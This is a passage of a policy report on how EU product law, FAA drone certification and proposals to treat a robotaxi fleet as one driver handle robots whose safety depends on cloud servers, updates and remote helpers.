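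This division of work could succeed if the two authorities exchanged the right information. The safety case would have to state what outside help the car needs, for example that 99% of its requests are answered within 20 seconds, and what the car does when they aren't. The local authority could then test whether the operator can meet that condition during a blackout with half its staff unavailable. Without such a statement, the approving authority may assume that someone else will check the helpers, while the local authority may take the approval as proof that the cars don't need them.

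## European product law for robots that depend on a cloud service

The UN rules cover only road vehicles. Other robots in Europe come under general product law, which developed around machines that were finished before sale. Suppose a company sells a wheeled, two-armed robot that fetches and sorts parts for factory workers. Its on-board computers move the arms and stop the robot when a laser scanner detects someone too close. The company's servers turn workers' speech into instructions and plan the steps of each job. Once a month, the company sends every robot a new version of the policy that controls its arms.

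Several laws will apply to this parts robot, starting on different dates. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the cybersecurity of connected products. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the act's two start dates.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
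| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### One mark on each robot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It requires the manufacturer to assess the robot's risks, meet a long list of safety requirements and document how it did so. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the robot before selling it. The cloud servers don't get their own CE marking under this regulation, even though the robot can't plan a job without them.

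For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own design and production without an outside inspector, and must ensure that later units match the design. One assessment covers many units, as with type approval, but here the company that wants to sell the robot also approves it.

If the maker sold the same robot for home use, the Machinery Regulation might not apply, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot that only vacuums also looks like an appliance, but a two-armed machine that lifts boxes and opens doors is harder to classify.

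Manufacturers usually follow technical standards to show that they meet the requirements. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition in two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation in a workplace. The EU formally recognises harmonised standards as evidence of conformity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until the EU publishes these, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

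### Twenty robots as one machine

Some fleets could count as a single machine under the regulation's definition of machinery. The definition includes a group of machines arranged and controlled "so that they function as an integral whole" for the same end. Twenty robots that take orders from one dispatcher and deliver parts to one assembly line could well meet it.

The manufacturer of the whole group would then have to assess the risks from interactions between the robots. An emergency stop on one robot would also have to be able to stop the others if it would be dangerous for them to keep operating. An inspector could test this by pressing the stop button on a robot in a narrow aisle while three others approach it.

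The regulation can treat a fleet as one machine only if its robots are under common control and serve a common purpose. That probably excludes robots in twenty separate factories that merely run the same policy, even though a bad update could make them all fail on the same morning.

It may also be unclear who has to make the assessment. Under the regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A factory that buys twenty robots from one supplier and a dispatcher program from another might become the manufacturer of the combined machine, even though it has no access to the planning software on the robot maker's servers.

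### Safety functions that learn

An outside body must take part in the assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer can ask this body to examine the design, approve the company's whole quality system or check each unit. When the learning system is built into a larger machine, the outside body assesses only the learning system.

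The parts robot's laser scanner follows fixed rules, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. Suppose the maker replaces the scanner with cameras and a neural network that learns to recognise people from images recorded in customers' factories. If the network keeps changing on the robot, the requirement clearly applies. If engineers instead retrain it centrally and send out a fixed version every month, this is less clear, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that each version stays the same once installed, but that argument seems weak when data from the fleet changes the safety function every month.

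Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and a person must be able to correct them at any time. They must be able to record data about safety decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year. For all machines, a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years.

These records could still omit changes to the cloud planner. The regulation requires the robot to identify the safety-critical software installed on it, but the planner runs on a server. The maker could make these changes traceable by attaching a version number to every plan, as the phone-packing system did to its replies.

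### Losing the connection

The European Union's machinery rules prohibit hazards from arising when a network connection fails, fluctuates or comes back. The robot must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and its protective devices must either keep working or stop it. A tester could cut the connection while the parts robot holds a gearbox over a bench, then restore it a minute later. If the server resent the old plan, the arm might move into a space that a worker had since entered.

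This requirement refers to the network connection. A server that stays connected but takes 30 seconds to answer is a different fault, much like the one in the San Francisco blackout, when the remote helpers were busy. The regulation's general requirements for control systems should cover this fault.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. This makes the design advice from Ando and *Physical AI* a legal duty for robots like this one. It gives inspectors good reason to test the stopping function on a single robot with the cloud switched off.

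Another rule could make a whole fleet stop together. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

Suppose the maker supervises 500 robots in 25 factories from one data centre. On a strict reading of the rule, an outage there would stop all 500. If each factory ran the supervisory software on its own computer, the failure of one computer would stop only the 20 robots in that factory. An evaluator would therefore have to ask where the software runs and how many robots depend on it.

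Stopping is usually safe for a robot on wheels, but a humanoid may fall over when its power is cut. ISO 25785-1 is a standards project for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including those with legs. If the maker put its two-armed robot on legs, an evaluator would need to check how the robot reaches a stable position before shutting down, and whether several robots have room to do so at once.

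### When an update makes a new product

Once a robot is in service, only a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the old directive gave little guidance on what this meant, so machine makers, safety experts and national bodies had to judge for themselves. The new definition includes digital changes and sets several conditions, all of which must hold:

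- The change takes place after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The definition has these consequences for the parts robot.

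| Change | Planned by the maker? | New protection of the listed kinds? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly policy update within the original speed and force limits | Yes | No | No |
| Planned update that turns out to move the arms closer to workers | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Factory installs other software that doubles the arms' speed, and links a light curtain to the safety controls | No | Yes | Yes |
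| Factory installs other software that slightly raises the risk, and gives workers extra training | No | No | No |

A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when somebody crosses it. In the third case, the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the modified robot. A private owner who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt.

Updates that the maker planned are the most worrying case, because they don't count as substantial modifications, however they affect the risk. According to the preamble, the original risk assessment should instead cover the software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale. But a maker that sells a robot in January 2027 can't know what the robot's policy will do in 2030. It can realistically assess only the limits that future versions must stay within and the tests they must pass.

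A robot updated monthly over a ten-year life would receive about 120 updates under one CE marking. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a hazard that the maker's tests miss. The chance that at least one update does is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

After the sale, a maker that has reason to believe a robot no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if there is a danger. But this duty begins only when somebody notices the problem.

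### Changes fixed in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documents. Other changes may require a new assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

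A plan for the parts robot could allow monthly retraining on data from customers' factories but forbid changes to its speed and force limits. Each new version might have to pass tests on 30 robots, including some with worn grippers and slightly misaligned cameras, and then run in two factories for a week before the other factories receive it. The plan could also set the number of near misses after which the maker would restore the old version.

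This would improve considerably on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for planned changes, which doesn't itself specify a test that each update has to pass. The FDA also reviews the plan before the changes happen. When a robot maker assesses its own product, no outsider has to read its plan before the updates begin.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act's rule on changes fixed in advance no longer applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

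The Commission must carry over a list of the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. The list omits the article containing the rule on changes fixed in advance, but it includes the requirements for technical documents, which in the AI Act include a description of such changes. Manufacturers might therefore have to describe their planned updates in detail, while the Machinery Regulation's own definition still determined which ones needed a new assessment.

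The machinery change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with safety standards. Before the deal, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that rules for each product sector should contain the AI requirements. The digital-rights group EDRi opposed the change, and its *AI Omnibus deal* called on lawmakers to reject what it considered a rollback of safeguards.

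Industry's concern about duplicate assessments is reasonable. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine, but that this depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the new AI requirements have to.

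Even then, the high-risk requirements may not apply to the parts robot's cloud planner. An AI component of a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the European Union's amended definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks. According to the preamble, systems intended only for automation or user assistance don't have a safety function. The planner and the speech system seem to fit that description.

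A component can also qualify if its failure would endanger people. An evaluator could argue that a planner that sends the arms towards a worker meets this condition, but the maker would reply that the on-board scanner stops the robot in time. Even if the evaluator were right, the planner would be high-risk only if the robot also needed an outside assessment.

### Which parts of the cloud belong to the robot?

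The Cyber Resilience Act has a clearer test for when a cloud service counts as part of a product. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, the Commission's final guidance treats remote data processing as part of a product if the processing takes place at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for its development. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance, published in July, isn't binding, but that authorities will probably use it.

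The function doesn't have to be central, a point that Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* draws from the Commission's March 2026 draft. If the parts robot can still carry boxes without the speech server but can no longer understand speech, the server passes the test.

The new Product Liability Directive uses almost the same test, but it governs compensation after a defective product injures somebody or damages their property. It defines a "related service" as a digital service connected to a product so that the product would lose a function without it. If the service is within the manufacturer's control, it counts as a component, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A service from another company can also be within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it or agrees to its use.

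Applied to the parts robot, the two tests give mostly similar results.

| Part of the service | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition and planning, with the maker's own software | In | In |
| A language model rented from another company | Usually out as remote processing | In, if the maker integrates it |
| Server that delivers the monthly update | Probably in, because updating is a function | In, as is the update |
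| Computers that train next month's policy | Probably out | Probably out, but the resulting update is in |
| Subscription server | In only if the robot stops working without it | In only if the robot stops working without it |
| The factory's internet connection | Out | Out |

The main limit of asking what the robot would lose is that this can miss the training computers. The robot would still work normally the day after they disappeared, so they seem to fall outside both tests, but they determine how every robot will move after next month's update. The maker's duties to develop a secure product and correct defects still apply to that update, but an evaluator who follows the boundary too literally might examine the delivery server and never ask who can change the training data.

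Product liability law and the Cyber Resilience Act can treat a robot's rented language model differently. If the model misunderstands "don't lift that" and the robot drops a crate on somebody, the robot's maker could be liable for the model as a component. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same model would usually be a third-party service. The draft guidance would require the maker to document its reliance on such a service, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*.

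Remote staff are harder to classify. A program that lets a helper see through the robot's cameras could pass both tests, but neither was designed to assess whether the helper is tired or has 40 other robots waiting. The internet connection is easier to classify. The maker isn't responsible for the network provider's faults, but under the liability directive a robot can still be defective if losing the connection makes it dangerous.

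The laws also cover different faults. Suppose the planning server becomes overloaded and sends an instruction ten seconds late. An overload caused by attackers is plainly a cybersecurity matter, but a security review might miss the problem if the maker had sold more robots than its servers could handle. The Machinery Regulation would require the robot to remain safe, and the liability directive might help an injured worker, but none of these laws expressly requires anyone to connect 500 robots to the server and measure the delay before the sale.

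### A flaw that spreads between robots

Security reviewers have practical reasons to look beyond one robot. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up feature of several models from the Chinese robot maker Unitree. A nearby attacker could take control of one robot, which could then compromise others within radio range.

A reviewer could find such a flaw by examining one robot, but would need at least two to watch it spread. The danger also depends on how many robots are close together and how quickly the maker can fix them all. An attacker who took over the update server wouldn't need to be near the robots.

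The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties suit problems that affect a whole robot fleet, because one report can alert authorities to a flaw in thousands of robots. Since September, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with the first warning due within 24 hours.

### Why manufacturers want a narrow boundary

Manufacturers worry that a wide product boundary would make every product assessment cover their entire cloud. DIGITALEUROPE asked for "manageable obligations" in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) and argued that the Cyber Resilience Act should cover a cloud service only if it is remote data processing integrated into a product.

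Suppose a company runs 40 products on one cloud platform and changes the platform 20 times a month. If every change required a new review of every product, the company would have to do 800 reviews a month. Most would have nothing to do with robots, and engineers might delay security fixes to avoid the paperwork. A manufacturer also can't inspect everything inside a data centre it rents from another company.

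The draft guidance partly addresses these concerns. Software that runs remotely and that a user only accesses isn't a product under the act, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Sorena reports that the guidance would focus the assessment on the parts of the system that store or process the product's data and leave out the surrounding environment. The maker of the parts robot could assess the shared platform once, refer to that assessment in all 40 product files, and examine the robot's planner separately.

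The objection is much weaker for the planner itself. The maker chose to put it on a server but could have put it in the robot, where it would clearly have been part of the product. If moving software to the cloud reduced the maker's duties, companies would have a reason to move the riskiest parts there.

The Commission could also require outside assessment of such robots without a new law, by adding a category to the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need it. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet another condition, such as uncertainty in existing methods of assessing new technology. The risk criteria include how many people a failure could affect, so a category for robots that depend on a remote planner would be easier to justify if the Commission counted everyone working near the fleet.

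## Delivery drones: certifying the aircraft without its control station

European lawmakers drew a separate boundary around robots and their servers in each law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed only one boundary for delivery drones. In November 2020, it proposed certifying the aircraft together with its control station, but under the final criteria it issued in early 2022, certification covered only the aircraft.

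The equipment left out of the aircraft's certification, which the FAA calls "associated elements", includes the pilot's control station, the data link, launch equipment and fleet-management software. A July 2021 memorandum, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, limits the term to elements that are "not airborne or directly affixed to the aircraft". FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), written for Amazon's MK27-2 drone, explains that the type certificate still lists, as operating limitations, either specific associated elements or minimum specifications for them. The FAA then considers the whole system when a company applies to operate it.

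### Why the FAA moved the boundary

The United States gave its reasons for certifying drones without their control stations in *Safety Assurance of Ground-Based Associated Elements of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), a paper for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Much of the ground equipment serves many aircraft. If fleet-management software is part of each aircraft's certified design, then a change to the software alters every aircraft and has to be recorded in every maintenance log. A company with 200 drones and weekly software changes would make 10,400 entries a year to record the same 52 changes. The FAA also considered its certification and maintenance rules impractical for cloud computing and mobile networks, because they were written for aircraft that carry everything affecting airworthiness on board.

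The paper compares associated elements to aviation fuel, which a type certificate specifies but doesn't otherwise cover. The comparison works well for a radio link, because engineers can specify and measure its strength and delay. It works less well for fleet software. Fuel that meets its specification behaves the same way in every tank, but a dispatcher's instruction to one drone may depend on where the other 199 are.

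The record-keeping problem is a good argument for keeping a shared program out of 200 maintenance logs, but not for testing it less.

### What "system" means in law

American law defines an unmanned aircraft system as the aircraft and the associated elements required to operate it safely and efficiently. The EU's drone rules define it as the aircraft and the equipment to control it remotely. Both definitions treat the aircraft and its controls as one system, but the FAA has still issued a type certificate for the aircraft alone.

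Descriptions of what was certified can easily mislead a buyer. In the ICAO Assembly version of its paper, the United States defined a "drone" as the aircraft plus its associated elements, then reported that certification would cover "the drone only". When Matternet (2022) announced the type certificate for its M2 delivery drone, it called the certified product the "Matternet M2 Drone Delivery System" in the headline. A hospital that read either text could reasonably assume that the certificate covered the control station.

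The boundary can also depend on the hazard. The Amazon criteria list communication links among the associated elements. For the Hummingbird drone from Alphabet's delivery company Wing, however, the FAA counts the control link as part of the aircraft when it assesses cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Airworthiness Criteria*, 2024). This is inconsistent but sensible, since an attacker who takes over the link can fly the aircraft.

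### Testing the Matternet M2

Matternet's M2 has four rotors and weighs up to 29 pounds at take-off. It can carry 4.4 pounds, such as a box of medical samples, as far as 12.4 miles, and cruises at up to 45 miles an hour. The FAA certified it in September 2022 after a four-year evaluation. Hogan Lovells' *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, an account by the company's lawyers, mentions thousands of flights and an FAA review that included the control stations, although the certificate is for the aircraft.

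Certifiers of conventional aircraft check the design component by component. For the M2, the notice in the Federal Register (2020) proposed testing reliability by having a pilot of average skill fly the complete aircraft across its whole range of permitted conditions. The aircraft would fail if it crashed, went out of control, left its permitted area or made an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. Matternet would also have to induce likely failures and show that the aircraft stayed under control.

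The FAA agrees the test programme, including the number of flight hours, with each drone manufacturer. A drone that delivers packages in a city needs more hours than the same drone spraying crops. The FAA does not accept any percentage of failures. After a failure, it decides how many earlier hours still count based on how much the manufacturer has to redesign, and it can reset the total to zero. Similarly, an evaluator of Waymo's cars would have to decide how many earlier miles still count after a software update.

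The later Amazon criteria require manufacturers to fly these tests with ground equipment that only just meets the minimum specifications. This is a good way to test one part of a system separately. If the drone flies safely with the slowest permitted link, an operator can switch to a faster one without repeating all the tests.

Aircraft hours can still overstate how thoroughly a manufacturer has tested the ground equipment. Suppose a drone completes 1,000 flight hours without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about one per 333 hours. But if the manufacturer flew 20 drones at a time from one control station, the station worked for only 50 hours. The upper limit on the station's failure rate is then about one per 17 hours, and each failure could affect 20 aircraft. Flying the drones one at a time would give the station 1,000 hours of testing, but never with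 the workload it would have in service.

### What happens when a part changes

Matternet later announced that it had received a production certificate, which allows it to build M2s to the approved design and issue an airworthiness certificate for each one. A change to the design goes back to the FAA. During the consultation on Amazon's drone, Europe's aviation safety agency pointed out that a long test programme would discourage such changes, and the FAA replied that it was still working on a procedure for them.

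Under the FAA's policy, changes to a drone and its ground equipment would have different consequences.

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| New flight-control software on the drone | The manufacturer needs approval for a design change and may have to fly more tests |
| New control station, where the certificate gives minimum specifications | The aircraft's design stays the same if the station meets them |
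| New control station, where the certificate names a particular model | The FAA has to change the operating limitation first |
| New route-planning software that meets every listed specification | The type certificate is unaffected, and any check depends on the operating approval |

The last change is the most worrying. The minimum specifications have to cover the critical requirements for performance, reliability, compatibility, alerts to the operator and cybersecurity. A new route planner could meet all of these and still send 20 drones to one landing pad at once, even if every drone was airworthy and every message arrived on time. Somebody would have to run the new planner with a full fleet, at least in simulation, to find the fault.

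### One pilot and twenty aircraft

The manufacturers of the M2, the MK27-2 and the Hummingbird all proposed to the FAA that one pilot supervise up to 20 aircraft. The FAA treats that ratio as the maximum for its test method, and requires manufacturers to show that their aircraft are reliable and behave safely after likely failures at the highest ratio they want to use. Unlike Waymo's remote agents, a drone pilot supervises particular aircraft, and must be able to reroute any of them or end its flight.

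The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected to the ratio. It argued that the chance of a pilot having to intervene with several aircraft at once must be "extremely remote", and doubted that this could be achieved given unexpected gusts and interference with satellite navigation. Both are common-cause hazards, since either can affect every drone in the area.

Suppose one pilot supervises 20 drones, and each needs one minute of the pilot's attention every ten flight hours. If the drones need help independently, the chance that one of the other 19 needs it while the pilot is helping the first is 19/600, or about 3%. If a gust front reaches all 20 at once and they all need help, the last drone waits 19 minutes. At top speed, an M2 covers its full range in about 17 minutes, so its flight could end before the pilot gets to it.

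A robotaxi can wait in the road, though this disrupts traffic, whereas a drone uses up its battery while it waits. The FAA therefore requires the aircraft to begin a predetermined action, such as landing, as soon as it loses its control link. Wing's drone must also stay safe after any foreseeable loss of outside services. But the lost-link procedure may never start when a pilot is busy with another aircraft, because the link still works. Waymo's service had the same problem during the San Francisco blackout.

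The FAA told the union that a manufacturer would fail the test if the ratio of drones to pilots caused a loss of control or containment. That is a system-level test, and the robotaxi rules have nothing as specific. But the FAA's reply doesn't mention inducing the same failure in all 20 drones at once. A gust front that hits all of them might overwhelm a pilot who can rescue one drone while the other 19 fly normally.

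### Part 108 and responsibility for the fleet

The FAA wrote these criteria for one drone model at a time. Its proposed Part 108 would set general rules for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA missed its 7 December deadline, as *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day. The August 2025 proposal is therefore still the latest public text.

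Under that proposal, the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible for its flights. It would appoint an operations supervisor, and flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. A delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones under a permit, but would need a certificate, with closer FAA oversight, to fly more. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates.

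A cap on the company's fleet limits how many drones a bad update could affect, which a cap on each pilot's workload does not. At 20 drones per pilot, a company with 50 pilots could fly 1,000 drones on the same program. The permit would limit that fleet to 100.

The cap offers less protection if companies depend on the same outside service. A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate third-party services, including automated ones that help drones avoid one another. If ten companies with 100 drones each used one provider, an outage could affect 1,000 aircraft, and none of the companies would control the server that failed.

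The proposal would also make the drones' safety depend on equipment in other people's aircraft. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones, though not around airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. It has a strong case, because a crewed aircraft's pilot may not see a 29-pound drone in time to give way. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. An evaluator would need to test the drone near an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, since a test with a broadcasting one wouldn't measure this hazard.

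### Who has to show that the whole works

The FAA's split lets a manufacturer improve its control station without recertifying every aircraft, and it lets several companies fly the same approved drone. UPS, which already held an air carrier certificate, made deliveries with Matternet's M2 drone in North Carolina and Florida under an exemption before the M2 had its type certificate. Matternet's chief executive, Andreas Raptopoulos, told Aerospace America that certification would let the company work with other certified carriers too.

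Each new carrier brings its own staff and procedures, so the M2's type certificate can't show that a new carrier's service is safe. The FAA can examine the service separately because cargo-delivery companies need an air carrier certificate, and it can attach conditions about ground equipment to the operating approval. The FAA therefore reviews both the aircraft and the service, whereas the UN rules for cars may leave the vehicle and the service to different authorities.

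Aviation also has licensed pilots, flight manuals that state operating limits, and compulsory maintenance instructions. The drone criteria require manufacturers to run a system for reporting software problems, and federal investigators examine serious accidents. If a control station repeatedly sends late commands, somebody must record the problem, and the FAA can restrict the operation.

Many other robots have no equivalent. A factory doesn't need an operating certificate to connect 20 robots to a new dispatcher, and nobody can expect the owner of a home robot to verify that a new cloud planner meets a minimum specification. If a regulator certified only the robot in these cases, it might never be tested with its servers. Where the maker also runs the servers, a regulator could reasonably require it to demonstrate the complete service and report its failures.

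Regulators should also be careful about copying the FAA's test method. The FAA didn't require a formal system safety analysis for Amazon's drone because it considered the aircraft small, fairly simple and low-risk. That drone weighs up to 89 pounds and has nobody on board. A robotaxi weighs far more and carries passengers through crowded streets, so its evaluators would need to analyse rare shared failures as well as count trouble-free hours.

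## The proposal to hold a whole fleet to account as one driver

The proposed rules for delivery drones would hold the operating company responsible for every flight. A similar idea for driverless cars, based on the driving licence, would treat all the cars that run the same software as one driver, with one record of offences.

Philip Koopman suggested a version of this after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. He wrote that a person who broke that law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, but state regulators had taken no visible action against Waymo. He wants something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated dangerous driving would force a company to suspend its service or keep its cars out of situations they handle badly.

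A points system gives very different results depending on whether the record belongs to each car or to the whole fleet. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, compares 24 violations in Austin with a fleet of 200 cars. If each car had its own record and lost its licence after three violations, and the violations fell on the cars at random, there would be only about a 5% chance that any car reached three. Even then, banning that car would achieve little, since the other 199 run the same program.

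### Who the law treats as the driver

NHTSA (2016) took an early official step in a letter to Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo. Google planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but federal standards defined the driver as the person sitting behind the steering control. NHTSA agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that if nobody in the car could drive it, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" did the driving.

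The letter gives the fleet idea little support. Google had described the system as a computer built into the vehicle, so on that reading each car would have its own driver. NHTSA also limited its answer to that design and kept the right to revoke it. Even for equipment standards, the answer settled less than Google wanted. The brake standard still required a foot control, and the agency had no way to test whether a warning light was "visible" to a computer.

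Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, proposed that the law treat self-driving software as a driver, a legal fiction they called the computer driver. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, and self-driving software blurs the line between the two. Under the proposal, state courts could judge the software's conduct by the ordinary rules of negligence, asking whether an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken more care in the same situation. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman's summary of the work, keeps product liability for its more usual role and uses negligence for everyday road mishaps.

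The question of whether two cars have the same driver arises only when somebody adds up events across cars. A negligence case concerns one event, so the court doesn't have to answer it.

California has begun to collect the information for such a total. Police there could not previously ticket a robotaxi for a moving violation, because the ticket had to go to a human driver (The Washington Times, 2025). Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to report a notice can lose its permit.

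The notices are weaker than tickets because they carry no set penalty, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), whereas a human driver pays a fine and eventually faces suspension. The police also don't have to send the department a copy, so the record depends on the company forwarding notices against itself. The department told reporters that it would investigate each notice and might restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer couldn't correct the problem (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Its new powers include limiting the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it can drive. In 2023, when the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

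The same rules require companies to report immobilised cars and to state whether several stopped at the same time, so an outage like Wuhan's would be recorded as a fleet event. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Few of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended that way, so most of that evening's disruption would be missing from the record.

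Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between two bodies. An authorised self-driving entity, which CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says will usually be the manufacturer or developer, answers for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. In a case like the blackout, the developer would probably answer for a car with no fallback when helpers are busy, and the operator for having too few helpers. Waymo could hold both roles, so the division would matter more for a taxi company that bought its cars from another company.

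The act also lets ministers issue notices over breaches that cause road users loss, damage or even "inconvenience". This power could cover a hundred cars blocking a ring road without injuring anyone.

| Proposal or rule | Who answers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's letter to Google | The computer in each car counts as the driver | Still on the agency's website, but limited to one design and open to revocation |
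| The computer driver | The manufacturer, for negligent driving by its software | An academic proposal that no state appears to have enacted |
| California's notices | The manufacturer | In force since 1 July 2026, with no set penalty |
| The British act | The developer for the driving, the operator for oversight | Passed in 2024, but the main scheme is not yet operating |

The British government first planned for the act to operate from 2026 but then postponed it to late 2027, according to a reference article, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services are already in force and took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

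None of the four expressly treats a fleet as one driver. California comes closest, because notices about different cars go to the same company and can lead to one restriction on all of them.

### The argument for a single record

The case for counting the fleet as one driver can be set out in steps:

1. All the cars run the same policy.
2. A fault in that policy is therefore present in every car.
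3. One change to the policy corrects them all.
4. Only one party can make that change.
5. A driving record is useful because it shows whether a driver is fit and puts pressure on whoever can improve the driving.
6. The record should therefore cover all the cars and belong to the party that controls the policy.

Waymo's school-bus recall fits the first four steps well. The pattern also holds for very small fleets. After a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider in California in 2021, investigators found that the software could misread a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles.

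The fifth step is that individual records work for people because the penalty reaches the person who has to change. An Austin school official told reporters that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a bus in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. A robotaxi can't improve its own driving in response to a ticket, but the company's engineers can improve it.

The fourth step is less secure. If one company writes the policy, another supplies the maps and a third employs the remote helpers, no single party can correct every fault. Companies also install new software in stages, so some cars may have a fault that others don't.

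Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion concerns only who should keep the record. A regulator can recall a thousand kettles with the same faulty switch without assuming they are one agent.

### What a single record can hide

A fleet-wide safety record may not reflect local differences, because cars with the same software drive in different places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, though that is a different measure over a longer period. A regulator in Austin would still want the local figures. Attaching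 the place, hardware and software version to each entry in the fleet's record would mostly answer this objection.

The objection that copies without a link don't decide together is harder to answer. A human driver who runs a red light can reflect before reaching the next one. When seven Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on 18 May, some may have made the mistake before the company knew about the others. Counting seven offences would treat the fleet like a person who had ignored six warnings, but counting only one would leave out the six other times that workers were in danger.

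A fairer record might give more weight to offences committed after the company knew of the fault and had time to act. The Austin school district's letter, which NHTSA published, lists 19 violations, including five that occurred after Waymo had said software updates were in place. Those five are the best evidence in the letter that Waymo's procedure for correcting faults had failed.

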